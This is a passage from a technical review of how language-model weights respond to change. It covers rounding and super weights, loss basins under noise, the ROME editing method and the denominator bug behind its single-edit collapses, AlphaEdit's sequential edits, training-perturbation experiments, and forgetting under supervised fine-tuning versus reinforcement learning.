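Rounding does little harm partly because it hardly changes the large weights. A simple method divides the weights into blocks and replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values between the block's smallest and largest. The largest weight keeps its exact value, but a very large one makes the rounding of the others coarser. If the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the permitted values are about 0.013 apart. Adding one weight of 2 makes them 0.14 apart, and every other weight in the block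 becomes either −0.1 or 0.04.

One large weight can make rounding less accurate for the other weights in its block, so small blocks limit how many weights it affects. Yu and colleagues found that they could use much bigger blocks if they preserved the super weight and clipped the other large weights before rounding. They also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy. The model can therefore tolerate some change even in a super weight, and deleting one is a much bigger change than rounding it.

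Rounding errors also resemble random noise, since they are billions of small changes with mixed signs. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much noise a model can tolerate by adding a random number to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B and increasing the typical size of these numbers step by step. Scores for arithmetic and general knowledge did not change until the noise passed 0.0015 per weight. The coding score had already dropped from 0.88 to 0.86 at that level, and it fell to 0.74 at 0.004 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the region where scores stay flat a basin.

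With seven billion weights, noise of 0.0015 per weight adds up to a total distance of about 125. Chen and colleagues then used gradient steps to search for the most harmful direction. In all three models they tested, the shortest move they tried along that direction destroyed every ability they measured. The curvature account would predict this result for a model with a few very steep directions among billions of flat ones.

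The basin depends partly on how performance is measured. Chen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, and noise inside the basin often changed the wording of the model's answers but seldom made them wrong. When they instead measured the probability of the correct text, performance declined smoothly from the start.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst possible. Chen and colleagues found that moving the weights from Qwen2.5-7B toward its official long-text version, which the developers had trained on similar data, was about as harmless as moving them in a random direction. The model degraded faster along the direction produced by fine-tuning on a general set of instructions. Ten steps of training on harmful requests produced a direction along which the model quickly became unsafe but kept its ability in mathematics and coding. Chen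 and colleagues describe this direction as close to the worst case, but that is true only for safety.

They also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any update. If $\sigma$ is the size of the noise on each weight and $d$ is the length of the update, then the average score of the noisy model falls by at most

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

They call this guarantee loose. With $\sigma = 0.001$, it no longer rules out a total loss once $d$ reaches 0.0025, which for seven billion weights is a typical change of only 0.00000003 each. The experiments give better evidence than the theorem does that ordinary updates can stay within the basin. In the Qwen2.5 family, the basin was barely visible at 0.5 billion weights and was nearly twice as wide at 32 billion as at 7 billion.

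### How ROME edits one fact

A model edit moves the weights in a calculated direction, so its effect could be anywhere between these extremes. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME changes one fact at a time, and they intended it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale use.

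ROME, like some other methods, treats a weight matrix as a lookup table, in this case the second matrix, $W$, of a two-matrix MLP. The first matrix and the nonlinearity after it compute the key from the activations at the subject's last token, and the value carries information about the subject to later layers. To change the model's answer about who is president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, ROME is meant to change the value stored under "United States".

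Researchers first choose which layer to alter, using a procedure called causal tracing. They add noise to the subject of a prompt until the model can no longer give the right answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer comes back. This points to a small number of MLPs, mostly in the middle layers.

To get a key that works in more than one context, ROME puts several random pieces of text in front of the subject, computes the key each time and takes the average, $\bar k$. It then uses gradient descent to find the new value, a list of numbers $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Joe Biden". The weights do not change during this search.

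Finally, ROME calculates a new matrix $\widehat W$ that gives exactly $v_*$ for the key $\bar k$ and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

$$\widehat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}\bar k}$$

where $C$ is again the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the stored keys. The first factor in the numerator is the difference between the value that the edit requires and the present one. The second determines which keys respond to the edit. Multiplying the whole expression by $\bar k$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, as intended. For any other key, the change is the error times an overlap, the formula that Hu and colleagues used to study side effects. The change has rank one, which means that all of its rows are multiples of a single row.

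The denominator is one number that scales the entire update. If it is 100 times too small, every change to the matrix is 100 times too big.

### Collapse after a single edit

Yang and colleagues tested how often a single ROME edit makes a model collapse. They took the 21,919 deliberately false statements in CounterFact, such as "Canada is a part of FIFA", and edited each into a fresh copy of the model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 sentences exceeded 1,000. This happened with 77 edits to GPT-2-XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama2-7b, or between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent of edits. The worst of the collapsed models scored within three points of guessing on a two-option test of physical common sense.

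Running a full set of tests after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a warning sign. They produced 23 edited copies of each model, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000, and found that higher perplexity corresponded to lower scores on every test. Locality, the usual check for side effects, measures whether the model still gives the same answers to prompts unrelated to the edit. It was much less reliable. In one comparison, a ruined copy of GPT-2-XL got full marks for locality, while one that still worked got zero.

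For GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits concerned a subject that was a single common word at the very start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write further false statements of this kind, and 469 of the 1,392 it produced (34 per cent) made GPT-2-XL collapse, about a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. A simple rule therefore identified the dangerous edits fairly well before anyone made them.

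Later the same year, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the cause of the collapse. The official ROME program departed from ROME's formula by using the averaged key $\bar k$ in some places and the key of the bare subject, with no text in front of it, in others. It multiplied one kind of key by the other in the denominator. The two keys are similar for most subjects, so the mistake hardly matters. But they were very different for the subjects that caused collapse, and the denominator was hundreds of times smaller than usual.

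A small example, with $C$ left out for simplicity, shows why this is so destructive. Suppose $\bar k = (3, 1)$ and the bare key is $(-0.3, 0.94)$. The correct denominator is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, but the mixed one is $-0.9 + 0.94 = 0.04$. If the edit should change the value by 1, it does so for the bare key, and the new fact is in place for the bare prompt. But it changes the value for $\bar k$ by $10/0.04 = 250$ and has a similarly inflated effect on every key that overlaps with $\bar k$, which badly damages the rest of the matrix.

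The table gives the counts from the first study and the measurements from the second. The second study also tested a corrected program that uses $\bar k$ throughout.

| Model | Edits causing collapse | Denominator in normal cases | Denominator in collapse cases | Highest perplexity in collapse cases, original program | Highest perplexity in collapse cases, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
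| GPT-2-XL | 77 | 9.60 | 0.04 | 26,085 | 71 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 12.78 | 0.04 | 25,909 | 52 |
| Llama2-7b | 21 | 2.63 | 0.01 | 10,575 | 33 |

The corrected figures are all within three points of the unedited models' perplexity. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) independently found the same inconsistency.

The two keys differ so much for some subjects because the first token of a prompt is a special case. In these models, it can draw only on itself, while later tokens can also draw on the tokens before them. In GPT-2-XL, its activations are quite unlike those of any later token. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the dangerous subjects, the subjects' keys became normal. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid this problem because they insert a marker at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. Without the marker, they collapsed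 too. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, also found that exceptionally large activations arise by a different route at the first token than at later ones.

After the correction, edits to the subjects that used to cause collapse mostly failed, succeeding only 5 per cent of the time in GPT-2-XL, 31 per cent in GPT-J and 19 per cent in Llama2-7b. The program had stored the new value under the averaged key, but the test question produced the bare key. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the question, success rose to 100 per cent in the two GPT models and 91 per cent in Llama2-7b. On reworded questions it was still between 17 and 33 per cent.

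The 21 collapses in Llama2-7b involve names that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." The corrected program prevents these collapses, but nobody has shown why the keys for these names differ. The same edits did not harm four other models.

Single-edit collapse therefore resulted largely from a flaw in the method. When GPT-J broke down after an edit to add the fact that Elon Musk had bought Twitter, the program had changed the weights far more than the formula called for. The breakdown therefore does not show that changing one fact can destroy a language model.

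### Damage from repeated edits

Fixing the denominator prevents the sudden collapse caused by one bad edit, but not the separate, gradual decline that Gupta and colleagues expect whenever someone makes many edits in a row.

In early tests, models declined quickly, though the speed depended on the method. Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in a row to Llama2-7b, using statements that had not caused collapse on their own. With ROME, the model's perplexity rose from 37.25 to 37.5, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68 to 67 per cent. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads each change over several layers, and to zero with MEND, in which a second network predicts the weight changes. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested various methods on several models and concluded that most methods preserve general abilities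 for a few dozen edits at most. By then, the models' safety had also suffered.

In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the direction of each edit. They collect the keys of facts that the edit should not touch in a matrix $K_0$, and find the directions that these keys do not use. These directions make up what mathematicians call the null space. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything else from the update $\Delta$, so that

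$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = W K_0$$

and the protected facts keep their values, however large the update is. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit looks for the update that best stores the new facts, with one penalty for disturbing earlier edits and another for size.

For example, suppose that keys have three entries and all the protected facts use only the first two. An edit can then use only the third entry. To raise the value under the key $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ by 1, AlphaEdit applies a weight of 1.25 to the third entry, since $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. This does not change any protected fact. However, an edit to a second fact, with the key $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, has to use the same entry. The projection turns both keys into $(0, 0, 0.8)$, so AlphaEdit cannot raise one value and lower the other. Keys for a real matrix have thousands of entries, but the protected facts still leave limited room for edits.

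The guarantee is also limited to one matrix and one sample of keys. AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if the sampled keys' strength along it is numerically zero, so the guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiments with the original code and extended them to 10,000. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer to the old one in 99 per cent of cases, but its score for leaving related facts unchanged had fallen from 89 to 69 per cent. Both results agree with those of Fang and colleagues, so the method had clear side effects even at a scale where its edits succeeded as claimed.

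These side effects mainly affected closely related facts. CounterFact tests for them with the same kind of question about a similar subject. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests with questions outside the scope of the edit, Llama3-8B scored 32 per cent before 2,000 edits and 33 per cent after. Damage that increases with the overlap between keys would produce this pattern, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

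With more edits, Llama3-8B also lost general abilities. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1, falling sharply after about 5,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse a request fell sharply at about the same point. GPT-J's scores fell much less on most of these tests, although it was weaker to begin with.

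Other results in the same study are hard to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested preferred the new answer in 48 or 49 per cent of cases, about what chance would produce. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98 per cent and Llama3-8B at 69 per cent. It would be strange if 5,000 more edits had repaired a broken model, and GPT-J showed no comparable collapse on the general tests. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may be filling up at around 5,000 edits, but they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation. Until someone settles that question, 5,000 edits is not a reliable limit.

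Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text. The usual scores did not reveal this because they only compare the probabilities of two possible answers, so a model can score well without being able to write a sentence. Part of the problem was probably a bug in the program that generates the text. Replacing that program brought the unedited models closer to the published results, but the edited ones remained incoherent. The researchers could not tell whether the rest of the problem came from the edits or from another bug.

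How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma2-2B, where it lowered the score for related facts from 86 to 55 per cent and the edited model preferred the new answer in only 45 per cent of cases. Gemma2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the running total, and Suresh and Hariharan think this breaks the method's assumption that a change in the matrix has a proportional effect.

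In a broader comparison from 2026, Ren and colleagues, who proposed the theory of fragile directions, tested several editing methods against a simple alternative that keeps new facts as text outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. They report that weight-editing methods consistently damaged core abilities, and that the alternative did better in every condition they tested. This finding is useful to anyone who needs to update a model's facts, but it does not show that the damage is unavoidable.

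Edits with a narrower aim face a similar trade-off. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) change the output of individual MLP units to stop a model from reciting particular passages, with at most five such changes per passage. They report that the balance between suppressing the passages and preserving other behaviour varies across models and over longer series of edits.

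On this evidence, the gradual damage is real and does not come only from ROME's faulty denominator, which AlphaEdit does not use. Better methods have postponed the damage from dozens of edits to thousands, at least in some models. Some of the worst figures may reflect faulty test programs, and nearly all of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. CounterFact may also exaggerate the damage, because its edits are false statements that conflict with other things the model has learned. Repeating the long runs with true updates, in several orders and with a working text generator, would show how much of the decline comes from the number of edits alone.

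## Experiments that disturb a model during training

Thousands of later steps can magnify a change made during training, whereas a change to a finished model takes effect only once. Researchers run the rest of the training twice, with and without the change, to see whether the difference grows or shrinks.

### Two copies of one run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the basic design in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image-recognition network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with the examples in different orders, so the copies received a new disturbance at every step. Kwok and colleagues disturbed one copy only once, by adding a small change to its weights. They then trained both copies on identical data in identical order and measured how far apart they ended up.

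The comparison works only if nothing else differs. Ordinary training is not exactly repeatable, because computers round their sums and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Kwok and colleagues eliminated this variation and confirmed that two copies trained identically finished exactly the same. Any difference at the end must therefore come from the one change and its effects during training.

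### The loss barrier

Since distance alone is a poor guide to how differently two models behave, these studies also measure the loss barrier. Take the final weights of the two copies, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and mix them in the proportion $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. The barrier is

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\big[L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\big]$$

The first term is the loss of the mixed model, and the other two give the loss expected if it changed linearly from one copy to the other. A barrier near zero means that both copies lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means that a ridge separates them.

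Two models can have a barrier between them even if they behave identically. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and should return the input unchanged, with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both return every input unchanged. The loss at their midpoint, $(0, 0)$, is 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5. Large networks also have many equivalent solutions, because reordering the units in a layer does not change the output. Kwok and colleagues tried to remove this effect by reordering one copy's units to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers did not fall, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might lower the barriers.

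Two models with no barrier between them can also give different answers to individual questions, which matters a good deal for language models.

### An early sensitive period

Kwok and colleagues separated two copies of ResNet-20, a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories, by changing a single weight at the very start of training. The change was smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. Changes made after only 0.5 per cent of training produced much lower barriers between the copies, and halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth of the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. A wider, shallower network was more stable, as was one whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the early sensitivity.

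Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with a change of just 0.0000001. In one image network, changes made before about step 2,500 led to high barriers and many different answers, while later changes had far less effect. When the copies see different data orders, as in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, the sensitive period lasts longer, taking up 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 and 20 per cent for a larger network on a harder task.

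An older result seems to contradict this, but both can hold if networks in the same valley still disagree about individual images. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained groups of 100 image networks identically at first, then let something random, such as the data order, vary between them. The final accuracies were spread nearly as widely when the variation began after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start. However, they measured accuracy rather than barriers, and the variation continued to the end of training.

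Pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained image network on a related task, changes of up to 1 per cent of the size of the initial weights left a barrier of 0.00. But more pre-training did not always make a model more stable. They fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, and on two of five tasks the last version had the highest barriers. OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, also became less stable with longer pre-training when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to the pre-training data, which would fit with other evidence that very long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune.

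### Distance and chaos

The simplest mathematical model of chaos in training treats the curvature of the loss as fixed. In a direction with curvature $h$, each plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the distance between the copies by $|1-\eta h|$. If that factor is 1.01, the distance grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. This model predicts steady exponential growth and a final distance proportional to the size of the original change.

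In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, neither the distance nor the barrier grew that way, and in ResNet-20 the curves for changes of different sizes almost coincided. In one of their fine-tuning tests, a change of relative size 0.00001 left the copies 39.4 units apart, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The final distance between the copies seems to depend much more on the training run than on the size of the change.

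This is evidence against chaos in the literal sense of steady exponential separation, though there could still be a short burst of rapid growth that levels off early. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, and the accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points.

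The weights of two models can also be far apart even when the barrier between them is low. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained pairs of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one model in each pair received a different text in one of the 256 rows of its batch. By the end, the weights of the two models were 44 per cent as far apart as those of models trained from different random starting points with different data orders, but the barrier was only 3 per cent as high. The replacement had not detectably changed the loss on held-out text. Fifty steps after it, the models had measurably learned the passage in that row, but by the end this learning was no longer detectable. Replacing readable prose with random characters disturbed the gradient more but did not detectably raise the barrier.

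A single unusual training example can therefore change the weights the model ends up with without lasting harm to its average score. Individual predictions could still change in ways the average doesn't reflect.

### The optimizer's memory

The optimizer is the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes. Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for every weight, one of the slope $g$ and one of its square:

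$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

Apart from some corrections, each weight then moves by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. Two models with identical weights can therefore take different steps on the same data if their average slopes differ. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a current slope of −1, a weight whose average slope was 0 gets a new average of −0.1 and moves up, while one whose average was 1 gets a new average of 0.8 and moves down.

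In the preprint *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat the weights and both of the optimizer's averages together as the state of training. They trained a language model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps and disturbed it at ten checkpoints. Changing either average by one part in 100,000 affected later updates about as much as changing the weights by the same proportion. So a checkpoint that contains only the weights is not enough to continue a run exactly, or to judge how sensitive the run is.

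Their sensitivity score estimates how strongly the next few updates would magnify a small change. It starts with a random change to the weights and uses calculus to follow that change through an update. It then combines three effects:

$$N^2 = R_\theta^2 + R_u^2 + R_\rho^2, \qquad S = \frac{\log N}{K}$$

$R_\theta$ is the change in the weights relative to their size, $R_u$ is the change in the update relative to its size, and $R_\rho$ is the proportional change in the scaling that Adam applies to each weight. For the small model, the procedure runs for $K = 3$ rounds on one batch. It shrinks the change back to a standard size after each round and takes $N$ from the last round.

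The score was highest at step 2,000 (1.116, or $N$ of about 28) and lowest at step 4,000 (0.163, or $N$ of about 1.6). Liu and colleagues then tested both checkpoints directly by changing the weights by one part in 100,000 and training each pair of copies for 200 more steps. The difference between the two copies' updates was 96 per cent as large as an update for the pair trained from step 2,000, and 4 per cent as large for the pair trained from step 4,000.

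The change at step 2,000 altered 35.7 per cent of the model's top predictions for the next token and 16.2 per cent of its answers on three multiple-choice tests. Only 0.8 per cent of the texts it generated stayed the same. The average loss hardly changed, and the two copies' losses differed by less than 0.06 in all tests of this kind. Copies that separated at step 2,000 still differed in about 27 per cent of their top predictions 1,000 steps later, compared with 1 to 1.5 per cent for copies that separated at step 4,000.

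The experiments show that sensitivity varies a great deal within a run, but the score may not be the best way to find the sensitive periods. The training schedule set the learning rate nearly four times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the score. When Liu and colleagues compared separate runs at the same step and nearly the same learning rate, the checkpoint with the higher score typically had slightly fewer changed predictions. Adding the score to simpler measurements did not consistently improve forecasts for a held-out run. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a way to rank checkpoints and say that it does not estimate the growth rate used in chaos theory.

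### Why the larger model changed less

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an OLMo model of 1.485 billion weights. On average, only about 2.3 per cent of its top predictions had changed, both after 200 steps and after 1,000. The two experiments differ in almost everything, so comparing them does not show that twenty times as many weights make a model fifteen times as stable.

| | 76.8 million weights | 1.485 billion weights |
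|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A model that had already finished pre-training |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0008 | 0.00002 |
| What the figures describe | One change at the most sensitive checkpoint | Average over 28 conditions |
| Top predictions changed after 200 steps | 35.7% | 2.3% |
| Test answers changed after 200 steps | 16.2% | 0.2 to 1.5%, depending on the test |
| Generated texts unchanged after 200 steps | 0.8% | 65.7% |

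A learning rate 40 times lower gives a small difference much less opportunity to grow. Kwok and colleagues' results also suggest that a pre-trained model would be more stable at any size. The choice of checkpoint matters as much. From its least sensitive checkpoint, the small model changed fewer top predictions than the large model did on average. A fair test of the effect of size would train both models from scratch with comparable recipes and disturb them at matching points in training.

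### Making training less sensitive

Liu and colleagues also tried to suppress the divergence. They calculated the scores in one run, then trained the model again. During the periods that had scored highest, steps 1,500 to 3,000 and 3,500 to 4,000, they lowered the learning rate, gave past gradients less weight and limited the size of each update.

Repeating the change at step 2,000 in this steadier run altered 0.83 per cent of top predictions and 0.07 per cent of test answers, and 88.3 per cent of generated texts stayed the same. However, the final loss was 4.03 instead of 3.92, which raises perplexity from about 50 to 56. That is a substantial drop in quality for a method meant to make two runs agree. Each cautious step also took about a fifth longer.

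The sensitivity score contributed little to this success. A schedule that applied the same precautions wherever the gradient was largest reduced the share of changed predictions to 0.76 per cent with almost the same loss, though the share of generated texts it preserved was about eight percentage points lower. Most of the benefit seems to come from smaller, steadier updates. The experiment did not test whether such updates protect a model's existing abilities when developers train it on something new.

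### Why the average hides the changes

A model often has two or more nearly equal candidates for the next token. If the probabilities of two candidates go from 31 and 30 per cent to 30 and 31, the top prediction changes, but the loss at that position changes by only about 0.03, whichever of the two is correct. If one candidate is far ahead, a shift this small doesn't change the top prediction. Liu and colleagues note that the top prediction cannot change if every raw score, before conversion to a probability, moves by less than half the gap between the top two scores. A researcher could therefore identify in advance which predictions might change, even without knowing which candidate will end up on top.

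Gains and losses also cancel out. On a sample of 200 two-option questions about everyday physics, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 answers but left accuracy unchanged at 56.0 per cent. With only two options, every altered answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so there must have been 14 of each. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers.

Comparing whole generated texts, by contrast, can make two similar models look very different. Each word depends on the ones before it, so one change can alter the rest of the text. If each token had an independent 0.83 per cent chance of changing, about 41 per cent of 64-token texts would differ somewhere. In the steadier run only 11.7 per cent did, presumably because the near-ties were concentrated in a few texts.

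### Changed answers and lost ability

A changed answer is weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. The small model answered 56 per cent of the two-option questions correctly, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If each of its answers was either reliably correct or random, only about 12 per cent were reliable, so most of the 28 changes were probably one random answer replacing another.

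Stronger models also change their answers from run to run, for a reason that has little to do with damage. If 80 per cent of training runs choose the first option on each of a group of two-option questions, and that option is right for 80 per cent of the questions, a single run is wrong 32 per cent of the time and two runs disagree equally often. The two rates were similarly close in Summers and Dinneen's image networks, which had an error rate of about 10 per cent and disagreed on 10.7 per cent of images, while the accuracy of individual runs typically varied by about a quarter of a percentage point. In their small language model, 17.3 per cent of top predictions differed between runs.

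*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that if the share of training runs that choose an answer matches how often that answer is right, accuracy on a finite test must vary between runs. It also finds that performance hardly varies on the wider population of examples. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that image networks from repeated runs disagree most on examples they get wrong, but also disagree on some they get right.

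A model can lose an ability while its average score stays stable, so detecting a real loss requires testing each ability separately and repeating the run several times. Fine-tuning studies also need repeated runs, because changing only the order of the examples changes some of the model's answers.

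## Experiments that measure what fine-tuning makes a model lose

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a small neural network could lose much of what it had learned about one task when it then learned another. They called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

Some large language models lose about 1 per cent of their right answers after fine-tuning, while others lose more than half of the knowledge they appeared to have. Recent experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether this difference comes from the source of the training examples or the size of the training steps.

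### Counting losses and gains separately

Harmon and colleagues used 12 public tests to compare almost 30 released models with the versions their developers had started from. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right, and applied their correction for guessing to both counts. The table gives some of their results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, as percentages of all questions. The last column is their estimate of how many questions each model could answer beforehand without guessing, which is the most it could have lost.

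| Kind of training | Model | Lost | Gained | Known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| Further pre-training on code | Qwen2.5 Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Further pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1 Distill Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
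| Reasoning training on a small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning training on a large, mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning training on a large dataset of code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning training on a large dataset of mathematics | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed about 19 per cent of Qwen2.5's answers, but losses partly offset the gains, so the average score rose by only about three points. The worst losses came from large amounts of narrow training, as with OpenMath2, which lost more than half of its earlier knowledge.

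The losses also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 Instruct gained 19 per cent in mathematics and lost 25 per cent in the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture. That category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general.

Some of these changes are noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, lost 1.3 per cent and gained 1.4 per cent after RL training. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training hardly changed the model.

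Many of the larger losses involve the answer's format. Nemotron Code Reasoning often put its answers inside Python code, and some models trained on code did not answer with a letter when the options were numbers. Harmon and colleagues likewise attribute much of the gain from instruction tuning to better use of knowledge the model already had.

Averaging the weights from before and after training did not reliably restore what the models had lost. One mixture of OpenThinker3 and its starting model repeated words and phrases and usually gave no answer. A high loss barrier between the two sets of weights would produce this result.

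Causes are hard to identify from a survey of released models because the models differ in data, method and starting point all at once. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for large datasets. They grouped RL and SFT together because the two looked similar in their data.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

In a more controlled comparison, *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did find a difference between SFT and RL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Because poor settings can make any method look bad, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six tests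 of older abilities.

The RL models improved on the new task with almost no change in their scores on older tasks. The SFT models could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by losing older abilities. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by RL's use of the model's own answers, which researchers call on-policy training.

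Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. RL makes A and B more likely, with most of the increase going to A because the model samples it more often. In the ideal case, RL removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A ends up at 0.86 and B at 0.14. But if the SFT examples all use B, SFT moves nearly all the probability to B. Both models now answer correctly every time, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original.

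A short calculation shows that deleting the wrong answers is the smallest possible move. Let $p$ be the original probabilities, $P$ the original chance of a correct answer, and $p^*$ the original probabilities with the wrong answers deleted. Any model $q$ that gives only correct answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{1}{P} + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term is $\log(1/0.7) = 0.36$ for every such model. The second term is zero only if $q = p^*$. For the SFT model it is 1.95, for a total of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest of all the perfect solutions. The proof applies to an idealised form of RL, so a real run might not keep the ratio of A to B exactly.

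Unlike SFT, RL also makes wrong answers less likely, which could have explained the result. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. A version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like ordinary RL. A method that learned from both correct and wrong answers from outside the model behaved much like SFT. So the result depended on the source of the answers, and using wrong answers made little difference.

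If a model never writes a correct answer, on-policy RL has nothing to reward, but SFT can still supply an example.

### Whether KL divergence causes the forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This required many complete training runs, so they used a small image network. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions. They measured forgetting on the pictures of clothes.

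The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. A curve based on it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both SFT and RL. In the language models, it explained 71 per cent. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without knowing which old abilities to test.

Measures of how far the weights or activations had moved explained at most 58 per cent of the variation in the image network. One of these measures weighted each movement by how sensitive the old task was to it, which is close to the measure that follows from the curvature account. But that account applies only to small updates, and the updates here may have been too large.

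Another suggestion was that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent pattern to the 16-bit numbers used in training, which are too imprecise to represent very small changes. Models trained with 32-bit numbers performed just as well, and the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.

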